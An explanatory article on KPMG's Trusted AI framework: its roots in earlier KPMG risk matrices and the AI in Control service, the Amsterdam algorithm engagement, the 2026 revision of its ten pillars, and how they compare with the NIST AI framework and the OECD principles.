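# KPMG's Trusted AI framework: its principles, origins and use in client work

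## What the framework is and where it came from

KPMG Trusted AI is the framework that KPMG, a global network of accounting and consulting firms, says it follows when designing, building, deploying and using artificial intelligence. It consists of three principles (values-driven, human-centric and trustworthy) and ten pillars: fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, data integrity, reliability, security, safety, privacy and sustainability. KPMG's US firm published the framework in October 2023, and KPMG International launched it worldwide on December 8 of that year. The framework is KPMG's own policy statement and has no legal force. KPMG firms also sell advice based on it.

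Many of the ideas in KPMG's Trusted AI framework are older than its name. KPMG's British firm was already offering auditors a matrix of AI risks in 2017, and from 2019 the KPMG network sold a framework called AI in Control that covered much of the same material.

### The KPMG network and its vocabulary

KPMG is a network of legally separate member firms, each responsible for its own obligations. In announcing the global launch, KPMG (2023) reported that its firms operated in 143 countries and territories and had more than 265,000 partners and employees. KPMG International Limited, a private English company, issued the framework for the whole network but provides no services to clients, so a business that wants help applying it has to hire a member firm. This structure also explains some inconsistencies in the history below, since different national firms wrote different parts of it and their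 versions do not always agree.

Member firms sell audit, tax and advisory services. In an audit, accountants examine a company's financial statements and give an independent opinion that investors and lenders rely on. Advisory work is consulting, in which a client pays for help with a problem such as setting rules for its use of AI. Independence rules limit what a firm may sell to a company whose accounts it audits, so the US firm's October 2023 document, KPMG (2023), ends with a warning that some or all of the services it describes may be prohibited for audit clients. Many companies also employ internal auditors, who check the company's processes for its management and board.

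Auditors of both kinds work with controls, which are defined, repeatable actions that prevent or detect a risk, such as reviewing a system's outputs every quarter or requiring approval for changes to a live system. People can argue about whether a company has achieved an aim such as fairness, but an auditor can use the records to establish whether somebody carried out the quarterly review.

### The British risk matrix, 2017–2018

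KPMG's first AI framework was for internal auditors. The UK firm offered them an "AI matrix" at a conference in November 2017. In its slides, *Artificial intelligence* (2017), the firm invited delegates to request the matrix, use it and send comments.

KPMG's white paper *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the fuller account. During 2017, internal auditors from five large British companies met KPMG specialists for a series of workshops in London. They knew of useful papers on particular problems, but of no model that set out the main risks of AI and the possible controls in enough detail for practical work. So they listed risks, outlined matching controls, and sorted both into categories. They considered several established frameworks for organizing the result and chose COBIT, a standard for governing corporate IT, because it covers how the enterprise is run as well as its technology.

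The matrix had 17 categories, 78 risks and 106 controls. AI development was the largest category, with 10 risks and 16 controls, while strategy had one risk and two controls. The category for business process controls had no figures, because its contents would depend on the system.

Much of this, such as access rights, suppliers and business continuity, would have been familiar to anyone who had audited IT. The harder problem was a system that keeps learning after launch. Companies normally require someone to approve a change before it reaches a live system. If a model adjusts its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, it changes without anyone's approval. KPMG conceded that it might be impossible to prove that no unapproved changes had been made. Its remedies included a named human owner who could override the system's decisions, detailed logs, and a way to reverse changes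 the system had made to itself.

KPMG called the matrix "an early attempt" and said that more than 100 risk and audit professionals were helping to validate it. Its evidence of demand came from polling a little over 120 internal auditors at its conferences in 2016 and 2017, of whom more than 80% were not confident about the governance of AI in their organizations. The sample was small and limited to people attending KPMG events. The white paper is also inconsistent about the share whose organizations already used AI, giving it as "nearly half" on one page and "around a third" on the next.

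### AI in Control and the trust anchors

On February 13, 2019, KPMG announced AI in Control, a framework for governing algorithms that came with methods, tools and recommended controls. In the press release, KPMG (2019) gave it four aims: integrity, explainability, fairness and agility. KPMG offered clients two services under that name. AI Governance set criteria for building and monitoring AI systems. AI Assessment reviewed a client's existing systems and controls, and tested individual algorithms on which the business depended.

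In the same release, KPMG announced a collaboration with O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. O'Neil said the arrangement would let ORCAA focus on ethics and accountability, and would use KPMG's experience of technology risk to scale up the review of algorithms. The release gave no details of how the two firms would divide the work. KPMG also had competitors in this market. BigDATAwire (2019) reported the launch alongside the US contractor Booz Allen Hamilton's "risk triage framework", which ranked the unintended effects of AI projects from annoyance to physical harm.

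The British matrix almost certainly became part of AI in Control. A KPMG brochure of the same month, *Uncover the full potential of artificial intelligence* (2019), advertised 106 typical controls for 78 potential risks, the same totals as in the white paper, and listed the white paper's two contacts, Andrew Shefford and Paul Holland, among its own. KPMG did not state the connection in the brochure, so this is an inference.

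In June 2019 the framework got a longer explanation from three KPMG partners and directors. Sokalski, Klous and Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Controlling AI*, called the four aims "trust anchors" and put resilience in place of agility. They explained the anchors as follows:

- **Integrity** means knowing where the training data came from, controlling how developers build and maintain the model, and checking that later changes have not defeated its original purpose.
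- **Explainability** means being able to give the reasons for a model's output, which matters most when someone has to act on it.
- **Fairness** means keeping bias out when the model is built and as it evolves. The authors warned about proxies: a postal code can stand in for ethnicity or income, so leaving those two out of the data is not enough.
- **Resilience** means that the model keeps working safely in use, despite attacks and faulty data.

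KPMG already had a set of anchors for data analytics. Financial IT's *KPMG Survey Examines How Businesses Use Data and Analytics* (2016) described "four anchors of trust" (quality, effectiveness, integrity and resilience), and the same four appear in KPMG's *Guardians of trust* (2018). Two of those words reappear in the June 2019 set. KPMG seems to have adapted its analytics scheme to AI, though this is also a reading of the documents and not something KPMG has stated.

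### The Amsterdam engagement

KPMG launched AI in Control with the City of Amsterdam as a client. Residents could use an online service to report problems in public spaces, such as trash on the street. An algorithm identified the type of problem and chose the municipal department that should respond. According to the KPMG press release, the algorithm would soon also set each report's priority.

KPMG worried that if the data showed where each problem was, the algorithm might learn a pattern tied to location, apply it as a rule and make biased decisions. KPMG gave no example, but one would be a system that learned to put complaints from certain neighborhoods at the back of the queue.

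Accounts of what KPMG was supposed to do about this differ. According to the press release, it would "assess" one digitized service. According to the KPMG brochure, it would "audit" several and review the city's framework for managing risk. Ger Baron, the city's chief technology officer, told Sokalski and colleagues that Amsterdam had wanted a partner to help develop a screening method for verifying and approving algorithms. These are different jobs, because testing an algorithm should produce findings about that algorithm, while designing a screening method need not produce any.

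The city had its own reasons for the work, which was part of a wider digital program. In the foreword to the City of Amsterdam's *Agenda digitale stad* (2019), Deputy Mayor Touria Meliani wrote that residents should be able to share their data safely and move through public space unobserved. In written questions, two members of the national parliament asked State Secretary Knops about the plan to check algorithms and whether a city should be doing this at all (Middendorp, Van den Bosch and Knops, 2019). Knops replied that Amsterdam first wanted to develop frameworks for testing algorithms it had made or bought, that it was free to do so, and that others could learn from the experience. His answer supports Baron's description of the project more than the brochure's, although he did not mention KPMG.

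No findings seem to have been published. In a later, undated account, KPMG said that AI in Control had "helped identify the risks" in the design and delivery of machine learning algorithms. KPMG did not name those risks or report any test results or changes to the system. Its Hungarian firm carried the same story on its website in March 2024, still under the AI in Control name (KPMG, 2024).

The city's own description of the algorithm, in the Algorithm Register's *Reports public space* entry (last changed in September 2025), is more informative. The system breaks the text of a report into words and gives more weight to distinctive ones, such as "rubbish", than to common ones. It then predicts the right category using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The city first trained it on 300,000 past reports. When the system is less than 40% certain, a member of staff chooses the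 category. The city reports an F1 score of 0.88, averaged across the categories, where 1 would mean no missed and no wrong assignments.

The city sees few risks here, since a mistake usually means that a report takes longer to reach the right department. The entry lists a data protection impact assessment and other privacy documents, but no assessment by KPMG. It also doesn't mention location as an input or any ranking by priority. If the entry is complete, location can influence the current system only through the words people type. We can't tell from the entry whether KPMG's concern was justified in 2019, because the algorithm's listed starting date is July 2022.

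*AI Governance in the City of Amsterdam* (Brom, 2021), a master's thesis written during an internship with the city government, suggests that the more serious bias lay in who used the reporting service rather than in its algorithm. Brom interviewed people who worked on the service and concluded that it favored residents who were more outspoken or had more trust in government. How far their reports should steer the upkeep of streets and parks was therefore a political choice, though the people involved had not recognized it as one. The evidence is interviews rather than a count of who reports what, but the finding exposes a limit of the approach KPMG had advertised. Even if an algorithm put every complaint in the correct category, quieter neighborhoods would still get less attention. Brom advised officials to analyze the bias that comes from using a system as well as the bias in its algorithm.

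### The Swiss version of June 2023

KPMG was still selling AI in Control shortly before Trusted AI appeared. The Swiss firm's brochure, *AI in Control* (2023), gives totals of 75 potential risks in 17 areas and 106 typical controls, which the firm had mapped to 37 COBIT processes. Elsewhere it gives 78 risks and 108 controls. The original matrix had 78 risks and 106 controls, so each pair combines one old figure with one new one. KPMG probably updated the passages at different times; it had said in 2018 that the totals were likely to change.

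The Swiss firm had not updated other parts to match the network either. It still listed agility among the aims, four years after *Controlling AI* had replaced it with resilience. It also said, without giving a source or date, that 35% of organizations have a high level of trust in their own analytics and that 80% lacked confidence in their governance of AI. The first figure matches a survey that Forrester Consulting ran for KPMG in July 2017, and the second matches the poll of conference delegates from 2016 and 2017.

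### The launch of Trusted AI

The US firm's five-page document of October 2023 sets out the principles and pillars, shows the AI lifecycle as a ring of five stages, and introduces a Trusted AI Council. This cross-functional group had established the principles and would keep them under review, guide their use and ensure that staff were trained.

KPMG International followed on December 8 with a release announcing both the framework and the appointment of David Rowlands, until then head of consulting at the UK firm, as the network's first Global Head of AI. His job was to carry out KPMG's AI strategy, which included giving staff AI tools and developing AI products for clients. KPMG presented both moves as part of a multibillion-dollar investment in AI, at a time when 70% of the chief executives in its own survey said they were investing heavily in generative AI. ITPro's *KPMG International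 appoints AI chief amid AI framework launch* also led with the appointment. Rowlands has since retired from the post.

Neither launch document mentions AI in Control or ORCAA. That Trusted AI descends from the earlier framework is therefore an inference, and the lifecycle is the best evidence for it:

| AI in Control, February 2019 | AI in Control, June 2019 | Trusted AI, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
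| Strategy and governance | Strategy | Strategy and development |
| Understand and design | Design | Data enablement |
| Model and train | Model and train | Modeling |
| Evaluate and assess | Evaluate | Evaluation |
| Deploy and evolve | Deploy and evolve | Deployment and monitoring |

Only the second stage differs much, with data replacing design. The resemblance is not proof, since any description of how people build AI would include some of these steps, but the stages match in number and order.

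The fairness and explainability pillars kept their names from 2019. Integrity used to cover the algorithm as a whole and now covers only its data. Accountability, which Sokalski and colleagues had treated as part of fairness, is now a separate pillar. Resilience is no longer a heading, but the word still appears in the definition of security. Sustainability has no counterpart among the four anchors.

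The larger change was that Trusted AI opens with commitments about how KPMG itself will use AI, whereas AI in Control was a product for clients. Trusted AI was also much less specific, with no controls in its 2023 launch documents compared with 106 in the 2018 matrix. KPMG (2026) addresses this gap in a separate guide to risks and controls.

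## The three principles, the ten pillars and the 2026 revision

The Trusted AI documents contain two levels of commitments rather than controls. The three principles describe in general terms how KPMG intends to use AI, and the ten pillars name the qualities an AI system should have. KPMG revised the wording in April 2026, changing the meaning of some of the definitions.

The same ten items appear under different names, which can be confusing. In the December 2023 press release, KPMG (2023) called them "principles" and, in the next sentence, a "ten-pillar guide". Sustainability Magazine (2024) called them values, and Energy Digital Magazine (2024) called them capabilities.

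### The principles

"Values-driven" means that KPMG's corporate values guide its use of AI. KPMG's *Our Impact Plan* (2026) lists these as Integrity, Excellence, Courage, Together and For Better. They apply to all of the network's work, so the principle adds little that is specific to AI. In 2023 KPMG described a culture that "operates to the highest ethical standards", but in 2026 it more cautiously described one that "seeks to always operate" to them.

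"Human-centric" means giving priority to the effects on people and using AI to "empower and augment" what they can do. KPMG kept this wording in 2026. *AI Manifestos* (2025), an article in the legal technology publication Artificial Lawyer, found this principle the most tangible of the three. It took the principle to mean that KPMG did not intend to replace people, asked whether this was real or good marketing, and concluded that for now it was probably both. KPMG's text does not promise to keep anyone's job. The same article lists KPMG services for in-house legal teams, including "substituting manual efforts" in drafting and preliminary review. A tool that augments one lawyer may also reduce the number of lawyers the team needs.

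The "Trustworthy" principle changed the most. In the 2023 version, KPMG promised to follow its principles and pillars and to strive to handle data ethically and lawfully. The first promise was circular, since trustworthiness is itself one of the principles. The 2026 version goes beyond data and privacy to cover the ethical impact of systems, their technical robustness and how transparently they operate. Its stated aim is for systems to be fair, secure and understandable.

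KPMG's Australian firm explains which pillars support which principle, but KPMG International does not. The Australian page, *Building trust in AI*, puts privacy, sustainability and fairness under the first principle (which the firm calls "values-led"); transparency, explainability and accountability under "human-centric"; and the other four under "trustworthy". The sorting looks somewhat arbitrary, because the page still carries the 2023 version of "trustworthy", which is mostly about data and privacy, yet puts privacy under "values-led".

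### The lifecycle and the council

KPMG's diagram names the five lifecycle stages without defining them. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for example, would decide what the model is for (strategy and development), gather past applications and repayment records (data enablement), train the model (modeling) and test it on cases not used in training (evaluation). It would then start using the model and watch the results (deployment and monitoring). KPMG's Australian firm describes the stages as a continuous process, so what the bank learns from monitoring should feed into the next version.

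The revised text puts more emphasis on the lifecycle. Nine of the ten definitions now mention it, all except reliability, up from two in 2023. Several of the old definitions were about how people should design a system, while most of the new ones are about how they should manage it. This matters for the bank because a model that treats applicants fairly at launch may stop doing so as the mix of applicants changes. Under the 2023 wording, the bank could have argued that KPMG asked only for a fair design.

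KPMG's documents disagree about when its Trusted AI council began. Its US firm introduced a council in October 2023, and two months later KPMG International described a "global" one. But *Our Impact Plan* dates the council to KPMG's 2025 financial year and the framework to 2024. Neither date fits the 2023 documents. One possible explanation is that there are two councils. In November 2024 Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG managing director, said in the Responsible AI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024) that she chaired KPMG's Trusted AI Council and was the Trusted AI leader "for our firm". Her wording suggests a national body. KPMG International may have later set up its own council or reorganized an existing one.

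The international council has six members, all KPMG insiders: four from the Global Management Team, which helps set the network's strategy, plus the Global Head of AI and Digital Innovation and the Trusted AI Leader. According to *Our Impact Plan*, the council also advances the network's AI strategy, so the people who review the ethical commitments are also responsible for increasing KPMG's use of AI. This could give the commitments more weight inside the network, but the council is not an independent check.

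KPMG has two core training courses, Trusted AI foundations and AI ethics. In its 2025 financial year it added learning plans that vary by function, grade and role, in place of general courses on what AI is. It also reports more than 320,000 completed training modules, but that figure also covers digital and data skills, so it does not measure how many people studied the framework.

### The ten pillars in 2023 and 2026

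The table paraphrases both sets of definitions.

| Pillar | 2023 meaning | April 2026 meaning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Design systems to "reduce or eliminate" bias against individuals, communities and groups | Manage systems to mitigate bias and promote "inclusive engagement" for everyone | Elimination of bias goes; inclusion arrives |
| Transparency | Disclose enough for stakeholders to understand clearly what is happening in a system | Make reasonable disclosures so that people know when they are dealing with AI, when AI made the content and when AI influenced a decision | From how a system works to whether AI is involved |
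| Explainability | Build systems so that they answer how and why they reached a conclusion | Give an understandable explanation of outputs, actions or decisions that suits the use case, context and audience | Explanations may vary; actions now count as well as conclusions |
| Accountability | Build in human oversight and responsibility, to manage risk and comply with the law | Apply "appropriate levels" of human oversight and uphold professional responsibility and quality | Risk and law go; professional standards arrive |
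| Data integrity (now "data") | Acquire data lawfully and check its accuracy, completeness, appropriateness and quality | Acquire and handle data in line with contracts as well as the law, and check its accuracy, integrity, completeness, relevance and quality | New name; contracts and handling added |
| Reliability | Systems operate consistently, within their purpose and scope and at the desired precision | Systems perform consistently, within their scope and at the desired precision | Almost nothing; "purpose" goes |
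| Security | Use "robust and resilient" practices against bad actors, misinformation or adverse events | Manage systems to guard against the same three threats | "Robust and resilient" goes |
| Safety | Design and implement systems to guard against harm to people, businesses and property | Manage systems to guard against those harms and harm to societal well-being | Society added |
| Privacy | Design systems to comply with privacy and data protection law | Manage systems to comply with it across the lifecycle | From design to the whole lifecycle |
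| Sustainability | Design systems to save energy, cut carbon emissions and support a cleaner environment | Use AI only where the purpose warrants it, and design systems to optimize energy efficiency and minimize emissions | A test of need added; the cleaner environment goes |

The change to security means the pillars no longer mention resilience, one of the 2019 trust anchors, although the revised "trustworthy" principle includes the similar idea of "technical robustness".

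### The changes that matter

Transparency has become narrower and easier to check. Few organizations could give every stakeholder a clear understanding of what happens inside a large AI model, and trying to do so would have overlapped with explainability. An auditor can easily check whether a bank tells applicants that AI influenced its decision. But the bank could satisfy the new definition with one line on the application form, without revealing what data the model uses. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), the British edition of the network's guide for clients, dates from the month before the revision and lists two transparency risks. One is that people cannot tell AI content from human content, which the new definition covers. The other is poor disclosure of how AI uses data, which now has no obvious place among the pillars, except where privacy law requires disclosure.

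The new explainability definition allows for different people needing different explanations. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know what counted against the application, while the bank's risk staff need to know how much each input contributed to the score. The weakness is that KPMG does not say who decides which explanation is appropriate. KPMG has also dropped the words "how and why" and asks only that the explanation be understandable, but an understandable explanation can still give the wrong reason for what the model did.

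The change to the fairness definition is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 text said "reduce *or* eliminate", so a company could already satisfy it by reducing bias. A more noticeable change is in the introduction, which no longer commits KPMG to deploying AI in a way that is "free from bias". No one could have proved that a loan model met that standard, so the revised text is at least more realistic.

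KPMG does not define "inclusive engagement", but the US edition of its client guide, *Deploying trustworthy AI*, suggests one meaning. It uses the 2023 definitions but includes accessibility under fairness, and advises companies to test systems with people who have disabilities and remove barriers before launch. If this is what KPMG means, the pillar would cover people whom a model never scores, such as blind applicants whose screen readers cannot handle the bank's online form. It would also cover the problem that Brom found in Amsterdam's reporting service, which favored outspoken residents. The 2023 definition fitted that problem poorly because it focused on designing bias out of a system.

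Accountability used to be the only pillar with a general duty to comply with laws and regulations. The 2026 revision replaced that duty with "professional responsibility and quality". The data and privacy pillars still mention the law, but only as it applies to data, so no pillar now refers to the law on discrimination in lending, for instance. A bank must obey that law anyway, so the omission matters mainly to someone who uses the ten pillars as a checklist. The new wording suits a network of accountants, who have professional standards of their own, but it is less clear which profession's standards should apply to a bank's data scientists.

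The data pillar's new reference to contracts covers uses of data that are lawful but that a contract forbids. For example, a credit bureau might let the bank use its records to check individual applicants but not to train a model, even if data protection rules could allow the training. KPMG has the same problem because its firms hold large amounts of client information under contract.

Safety now includes "societal well-being", which is much harder to assess than harm to people or property. A bank's loan model might make individually defensible decisions and still leave a district without credit. The wider definition gives the bank a reason to look for that pattern. KPMG does not explain how to measure this kind of harm or how much is too much.

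The revised sustainability pillar is the only one that could lead a company not to use AI at all. The old version was about design. David Rowlands, then KPMG's Global Head of AI, told Energy Digital Magazine in 2024 that people who build AI systems have a responsibility to consider sustainability when they design them. Under the new version, the bank should first ask whether the job needs AI, or whether a simple scoring formula would do it with far less energy. It is uncertain how strictly KPMG will apply this to itself. *Our Impact Plan* describes the firm's philosophy as "AI-first", meaning that it uses AI wherever that adds value, and a use of AI can add commercial value without being worth its energy. A separate paper on sustainable AI from the US firm (KPMG, 2026) defines the term in the words of the 2023 pillar, without asking whether AI is needed.

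### Pillars that are easy to confuse

The loan model also shows the difference between two similar-sounding pillars, transparency and explainability. Transparency means telling applicants that an AI system influenced the decision. Explainability means telling a refused applicant why, for example because existing debts were too high for the applicant's income. A bank can disclose its use of AI without giving reasons, or explain a refusal in a letter that never mentions AI.

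Security covers threats to the system, such as a fraudster who submits forged payslips or an intruder who alters credit records. Safety covers the harm a system can do, including when nobody attacks it. If the model approves loans that people cannot repay and they lose their homes, the bank has a safety problem. KPMG mixed the two up in the British edition of its client guide, which gives the security definition under both headings. The US edition defines safety separately. The distinction isn't exact either, since both editions count the deliberate misuse of AI to threaten people as a safety risk.

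Data problems are faults in what goes into the model, such as out-of-date income figures or training records that include too few self-employed people. Reliability is about how the model performs. It would be unreliable if it scored the same application differently on Monday and Tuesday, or if its error rate rose above the agreed level after an update. Bad data often makes a model unreliable, but a model can also fail on good data because of a programming error.

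KPMG places some risks under a different pillar than its definitions would suggest. The US guide lists a lack of meaningful human review under explainability rather than accountability, and performance that declines over time under accountability rather than reliability. A company that gives each pillar to a different team should therefore check that every risk has a team responsible for it.

### How far the text works as a standard

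The ten pillars are too open to be a usable standard, one where two people who examine the same system would usually agree on whether it passes. All ten use the word "should" in both versions, so they read as recommendations. KPMG has stricter rules for AI security. In its 2025 financial year, it launched a global standard with processes and technical steps that, according to *Our Impact Plan*, all member firms must follow.

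The pillars also contain no thresholds. Systems should perform at the "desired" precision, with "reasonable" disclosures and "appropriate" oversight, and the company that runs the system decides what those words mean. One bank might accept a model that wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy applicants, another might accept 10%, and both could say they had met the reliability pillar. In its guide for clients, KPMG likewise tells companies to compare the results of fairness assessments with risk tolerance levels they have set themselves.

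KPMG reports that by the end of 2025, 97% of its people had access to an approved AI tool that it had reviewed against the framework. It also changed its procurement process to seek alignment with the framework from suppliers. But KPMG does not explain in that report what a tool has to do to pass the review, so the 97% figure shows how widely it has distributed approved tools but is little evidence of their quality.

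The pillars can also conflict, and KPMG gives no rule for deciding which should take priority. The clearest conflict is between privacy and fairness. To check whether its model refuses more people from one ethnic group, the bank has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not make the model fair, because proxies such as postal codes remain.

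The US edition of the client guide contains both sides of this conflict. Under fairness, KPMG suggests testing how accurately a system handles data from different sub-populations. Under privacy, it suggests differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of randomness to data so that it reveals little about any individual. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large group but less so across a small one, so the added randomness can obscure the results for minorities, which fairness tests are often meant to measure. KPMG says only that the amount of randomness should suit the model and its use.

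The bank could ease the conflict, for example by keeping ethnicity data in a separate file, open only to the people who test for bias. But it would have to work this out with its own lawyers and statisticians, since the framework has no order of priority and no procedure for such decisions. The framework also gives no procedure for weighing explainability against security. The more precisely the bank explains its refusals, the more a fraudster learns about what to falsify, and the new wording about suiting the explanation to its audience helps only a little.

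KPMG says it leaves the text open to revision because AI is changing quickly. In 2023 it promised to keep reviewing its approach as the technology advances and as "legal, ethical, risk and regulatory standards mature", and it repeats this promise on its website in *Accelerate the value of generative AI with confidence*. Under the April 2026 text, the council is responsible for keeping the principles in line with new regulations and technology.

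This is a fair reason to revise the text, and it partly explains why the text is so general. A numerical limit chosen for the chatbots of 2023 might make no sense for a system that acts on its own, and a network that spans so many countries has to allow for very different laws. But KPMG could still publish thresholds for particular uses, such as lending or hiring, and update them when necessary.

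The April 2026 document does not list or explain its changes, which makes frequent revisions harder for readers to follow. KPMG firms have also continued to use the older definitions in other material. A client whose contract refers to KPMG Trusted AI should therefore make sure the contract specifies which version applies.

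## How it compares with the NIST framework and the OECD principles

Eight of KPMG's ten pillars have a counterpart in the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and nine have one in the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies. But some of the matching headings cover different things. NIST's framework also includes a process for finding and reducing risks, which the pillars lack.

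### What KPMG claims

Most of KPMG's claims of alignment are about its controls, not its pillars. In the US edition of its client guide, KPMG says the guide was "developed around" leading frameworks and regulations, such as the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how an organization manages AI) and the EU AI Act. *AI Trust* (2025), a US sales brochure, describes KPMG's matrix of risks and controls as "mapped to" the same three and to Microsoft's Responsible AI principles, which are company policy rather than a public standard.

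Pranesh Kara of KPMG in South Africa went further in May 2026, saying that the framework itself aligns with the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and "NIST security frameworks". The last phrase is unclear because NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is separate from its AI framework. The wording was probably a slip. In an alert about a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity, KPMG explained that NIST wants organizations to use the two frameworks together.

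None of these claims mentions the OECD, and the April 2026 text of the pillars names neither NIST nor the OECD. KPMG does not appear to have published a pillar-by-pillar mapping to either. It sells control mapping as a service, so it may have one that only clients see. The table below therefore compares the texts. A match doesn't show that KPMG borrowed anything, since most statements about responsible AI use the same vocabulary.

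### The two public frameworks

NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use on January 26, 2023, according to the framework's web page. NIST's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; privacy protection; explainability and interpretability; accountability and transparency; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Validity and reliability form the base for the others.

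NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* also divides the work of managing risk into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and training. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and monitoring it, and "manage" means deciding what to do about the risks. The functions break down into 72 specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems.

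NIST is revising the framework but has not yet replaced version 1.0. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. KPMG's April 2026 pillars touch on all three subjects: misinformation under security, inclusion under fairness and carbon emissions under sustainability. The revision could therefore move NIST's text further from KPMG's, so a company that relies on KPMG's claim of alignment should ask which NIST version the claim refers to.

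The OECD's members adopted their Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019 and updated it in May 2024. It is not legally binding. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, along with separate recommendations for governments. The five values-based principles are:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
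3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

### The pillars side by side

The table uses KPMG's April 2026 definitions and gives the OECD principles by number.

| KPMG pillar | Nearest NIST characteristic | Nearest OECD principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | 2 | Little; KPMG's new wording is closer to NIST's |
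| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | 3 | KPMG asks for much less disclosure |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | 3 | The OECD also wants people to be able to challenge a result |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | 5 | KPMG adds professional standards |
| Data | None | None | NIST and the OECD deal with data under other headings |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | 4 | KPMG leaves out validity |
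| Security | Secure and resilient | 4 | KPMG leaves out recovery after an incident |
| Safety | Safe | 4 | KPMG adds societal well-being; NIST includes the environment |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | 2 | KPMG asks only for legal compliance |
| Sustainability | None | 1 | KPMG covers energy and emissions; the OECD's idea is broader |

### Where the matches are weaker than they look

KPMG's approach to transparency used to be closer to NIST's. In the NIST framework, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why". KPMG's 2023 definitions of transparency and explainability followed almost the same division. The 2026 transparency pillar is limited to disclosing that AI is involved, while NIST's version extends to training data, the model's structure, its intended uses and who decided to deploy it.

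The new pillar looks more like the EU AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, mark certain AI-generated content, and inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. KPMG's disclosures cover the same three subjects in the same order. KPMG has not said that the Act prompted the change, but that would make sense for a network whose clients have to comply with it.

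The reliability pillar has a more technical gap. KPMG's 2023 definition at least mentioned the system's intended purpose, but the revised one mentions only its scope. NIST treats validity as evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. A loan model that gives the same applicant the same score every time and predicts late payments precisely would be reliable, but it would not be valid if the bank needs to know who will never repay.

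The privacy pillar requires compliance with privacy and data protection law. NIST describes privacy more broadly, as norms and practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. The difference is small in countries with strict privacy laws, but where the laws are weak, a company could meet KPMG's pillar while collecting far more about people than they would expect or accept.

KPMG's fairness principle is now closer to NIST's. NIST warns that a system can produce balanced results across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, which fits the likely meaning of KPMG's "inclusive engagement". NIST counts bias in data, in people's judgment and in the society that uses a system. Brom's finding about Amsterdam's outspoken residents is an example of bias in society.

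KPMG's accountability pillar now refers to "professional responsibility", a term NIST also uses. NIST takes its definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which uses the term to mean that people who design, develop or deploy AI recognize their influence on society. That meaning would suit a bank's data scientists better than accounting standards would, but KPMG does not say whether it intends it.

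### Sustainability, human rights and the right to object

Sustainability is not one of NIST's seven characteristics, but the outcomes listed under "measure" include an assessment of the environmental impact of training and managing a model. NIST also tells organizations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI, which resembles the test of need in KPMG's revised sustainability pillar. NIST's purpose, however, is to reduce the likelihood or size of harm in general, so a bank would have to consider a simple scoring formula even if its AI model used hardly any energy.

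The largest gap in KPMG's pillars is in their coverage of the OECD's second principle. The pillars cover fairness and privacy, which are part of that principle, but none is devoted to human rights, the rule of law or democratic values. For example, an employer might use AI to predict which workers will try to form a union. Even if the model were accurate, secure and unbiased, the employer told staff about it, and local privacy law allowed it, this use would conflict with the OECD principle, which covers labor rights. A reviewer working from KPMG's pillars could object only by stretching the meaning of "societal well-being" in the safety pillar.

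Some of this is in KPMG's other texts. The "human-centric" principle aims to augment human capabilities and unleash creativity, wording very close to the OECD's first principle, which mentions augmenting human capabilities and enhancing creativity. KPMG's client guide suggests special precautions for uses of AI with "safety or rights implications", but lists them under privacy. NIST's seven characteristics do not include human rights either, although the agency calls its framework "rights-preserving".

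The pillars also give people no way to contest a decision. The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to have enough information to challenge its output, and NIST's framework includes a process for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal. Under the pillars, a refused loan applicant could receive a clear explanation but have nobody to send a correction to. KPMG's guide goes further than the pillars, as one of its suggested safety controls has human moderators respond to reports of inaccurate decisions and reverse those decisions where necessary.

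### The process that the pillars lack

NIST's four functions describe the work an organization should do, while KPMG's pillars describe the system that should result. For the loan model, the bank would first name the people responsible and set how much risk it would accept. It would then record the model's purpose, the people it affects and the consequences of wrongly refusing a loan. Next it would test the model, including for differences between groups, and document any risk it could not measure. It would decide whether to go ahead only after these steps, with a plan for switching the model off if it failed. NIST expects organizations to repeat this work as the system and its surroundings change.

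NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so its framework is vague in the same way as KPMG's "desired" precision. But NIST requires an organization to determine and document its risk tolerance, which gives an auditor something to check the results against.

NIST acknowledges that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data is sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. Differential privacy creates this problem for small minorities. NIST does not rank privacy against fairness, but it asks organizations to resolve such conflicts openly and to be able to justify the result. KPMG's pillars contain no similar requirement.

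KPMG's guide supplies some of the missing process, and there is strong evidence that KPMG drew on NIST for this material. Several of the suggested controls closely paraphrase NIST's outcomes, including unusual phrases such as "downstream acquirers", meaning organizations that obtain a system from someone else.

| NIST outcome | What NIST and KPMG both ask for | Where KPMG puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Map 4.2 | Document internal controls for every component, including third-party technology | Accountability |
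| Measure 2.1 | Document the test sets, metrics and tools used in testing | Transparency |
| Measure 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of the tests | Transparency |
| Measure 3.2 | Find ways to track risks that are hard to measure with current techniques | Reliability |
| Manage 1.4 | Document the remaining risks to downstream acquirers and end users | Transparency |
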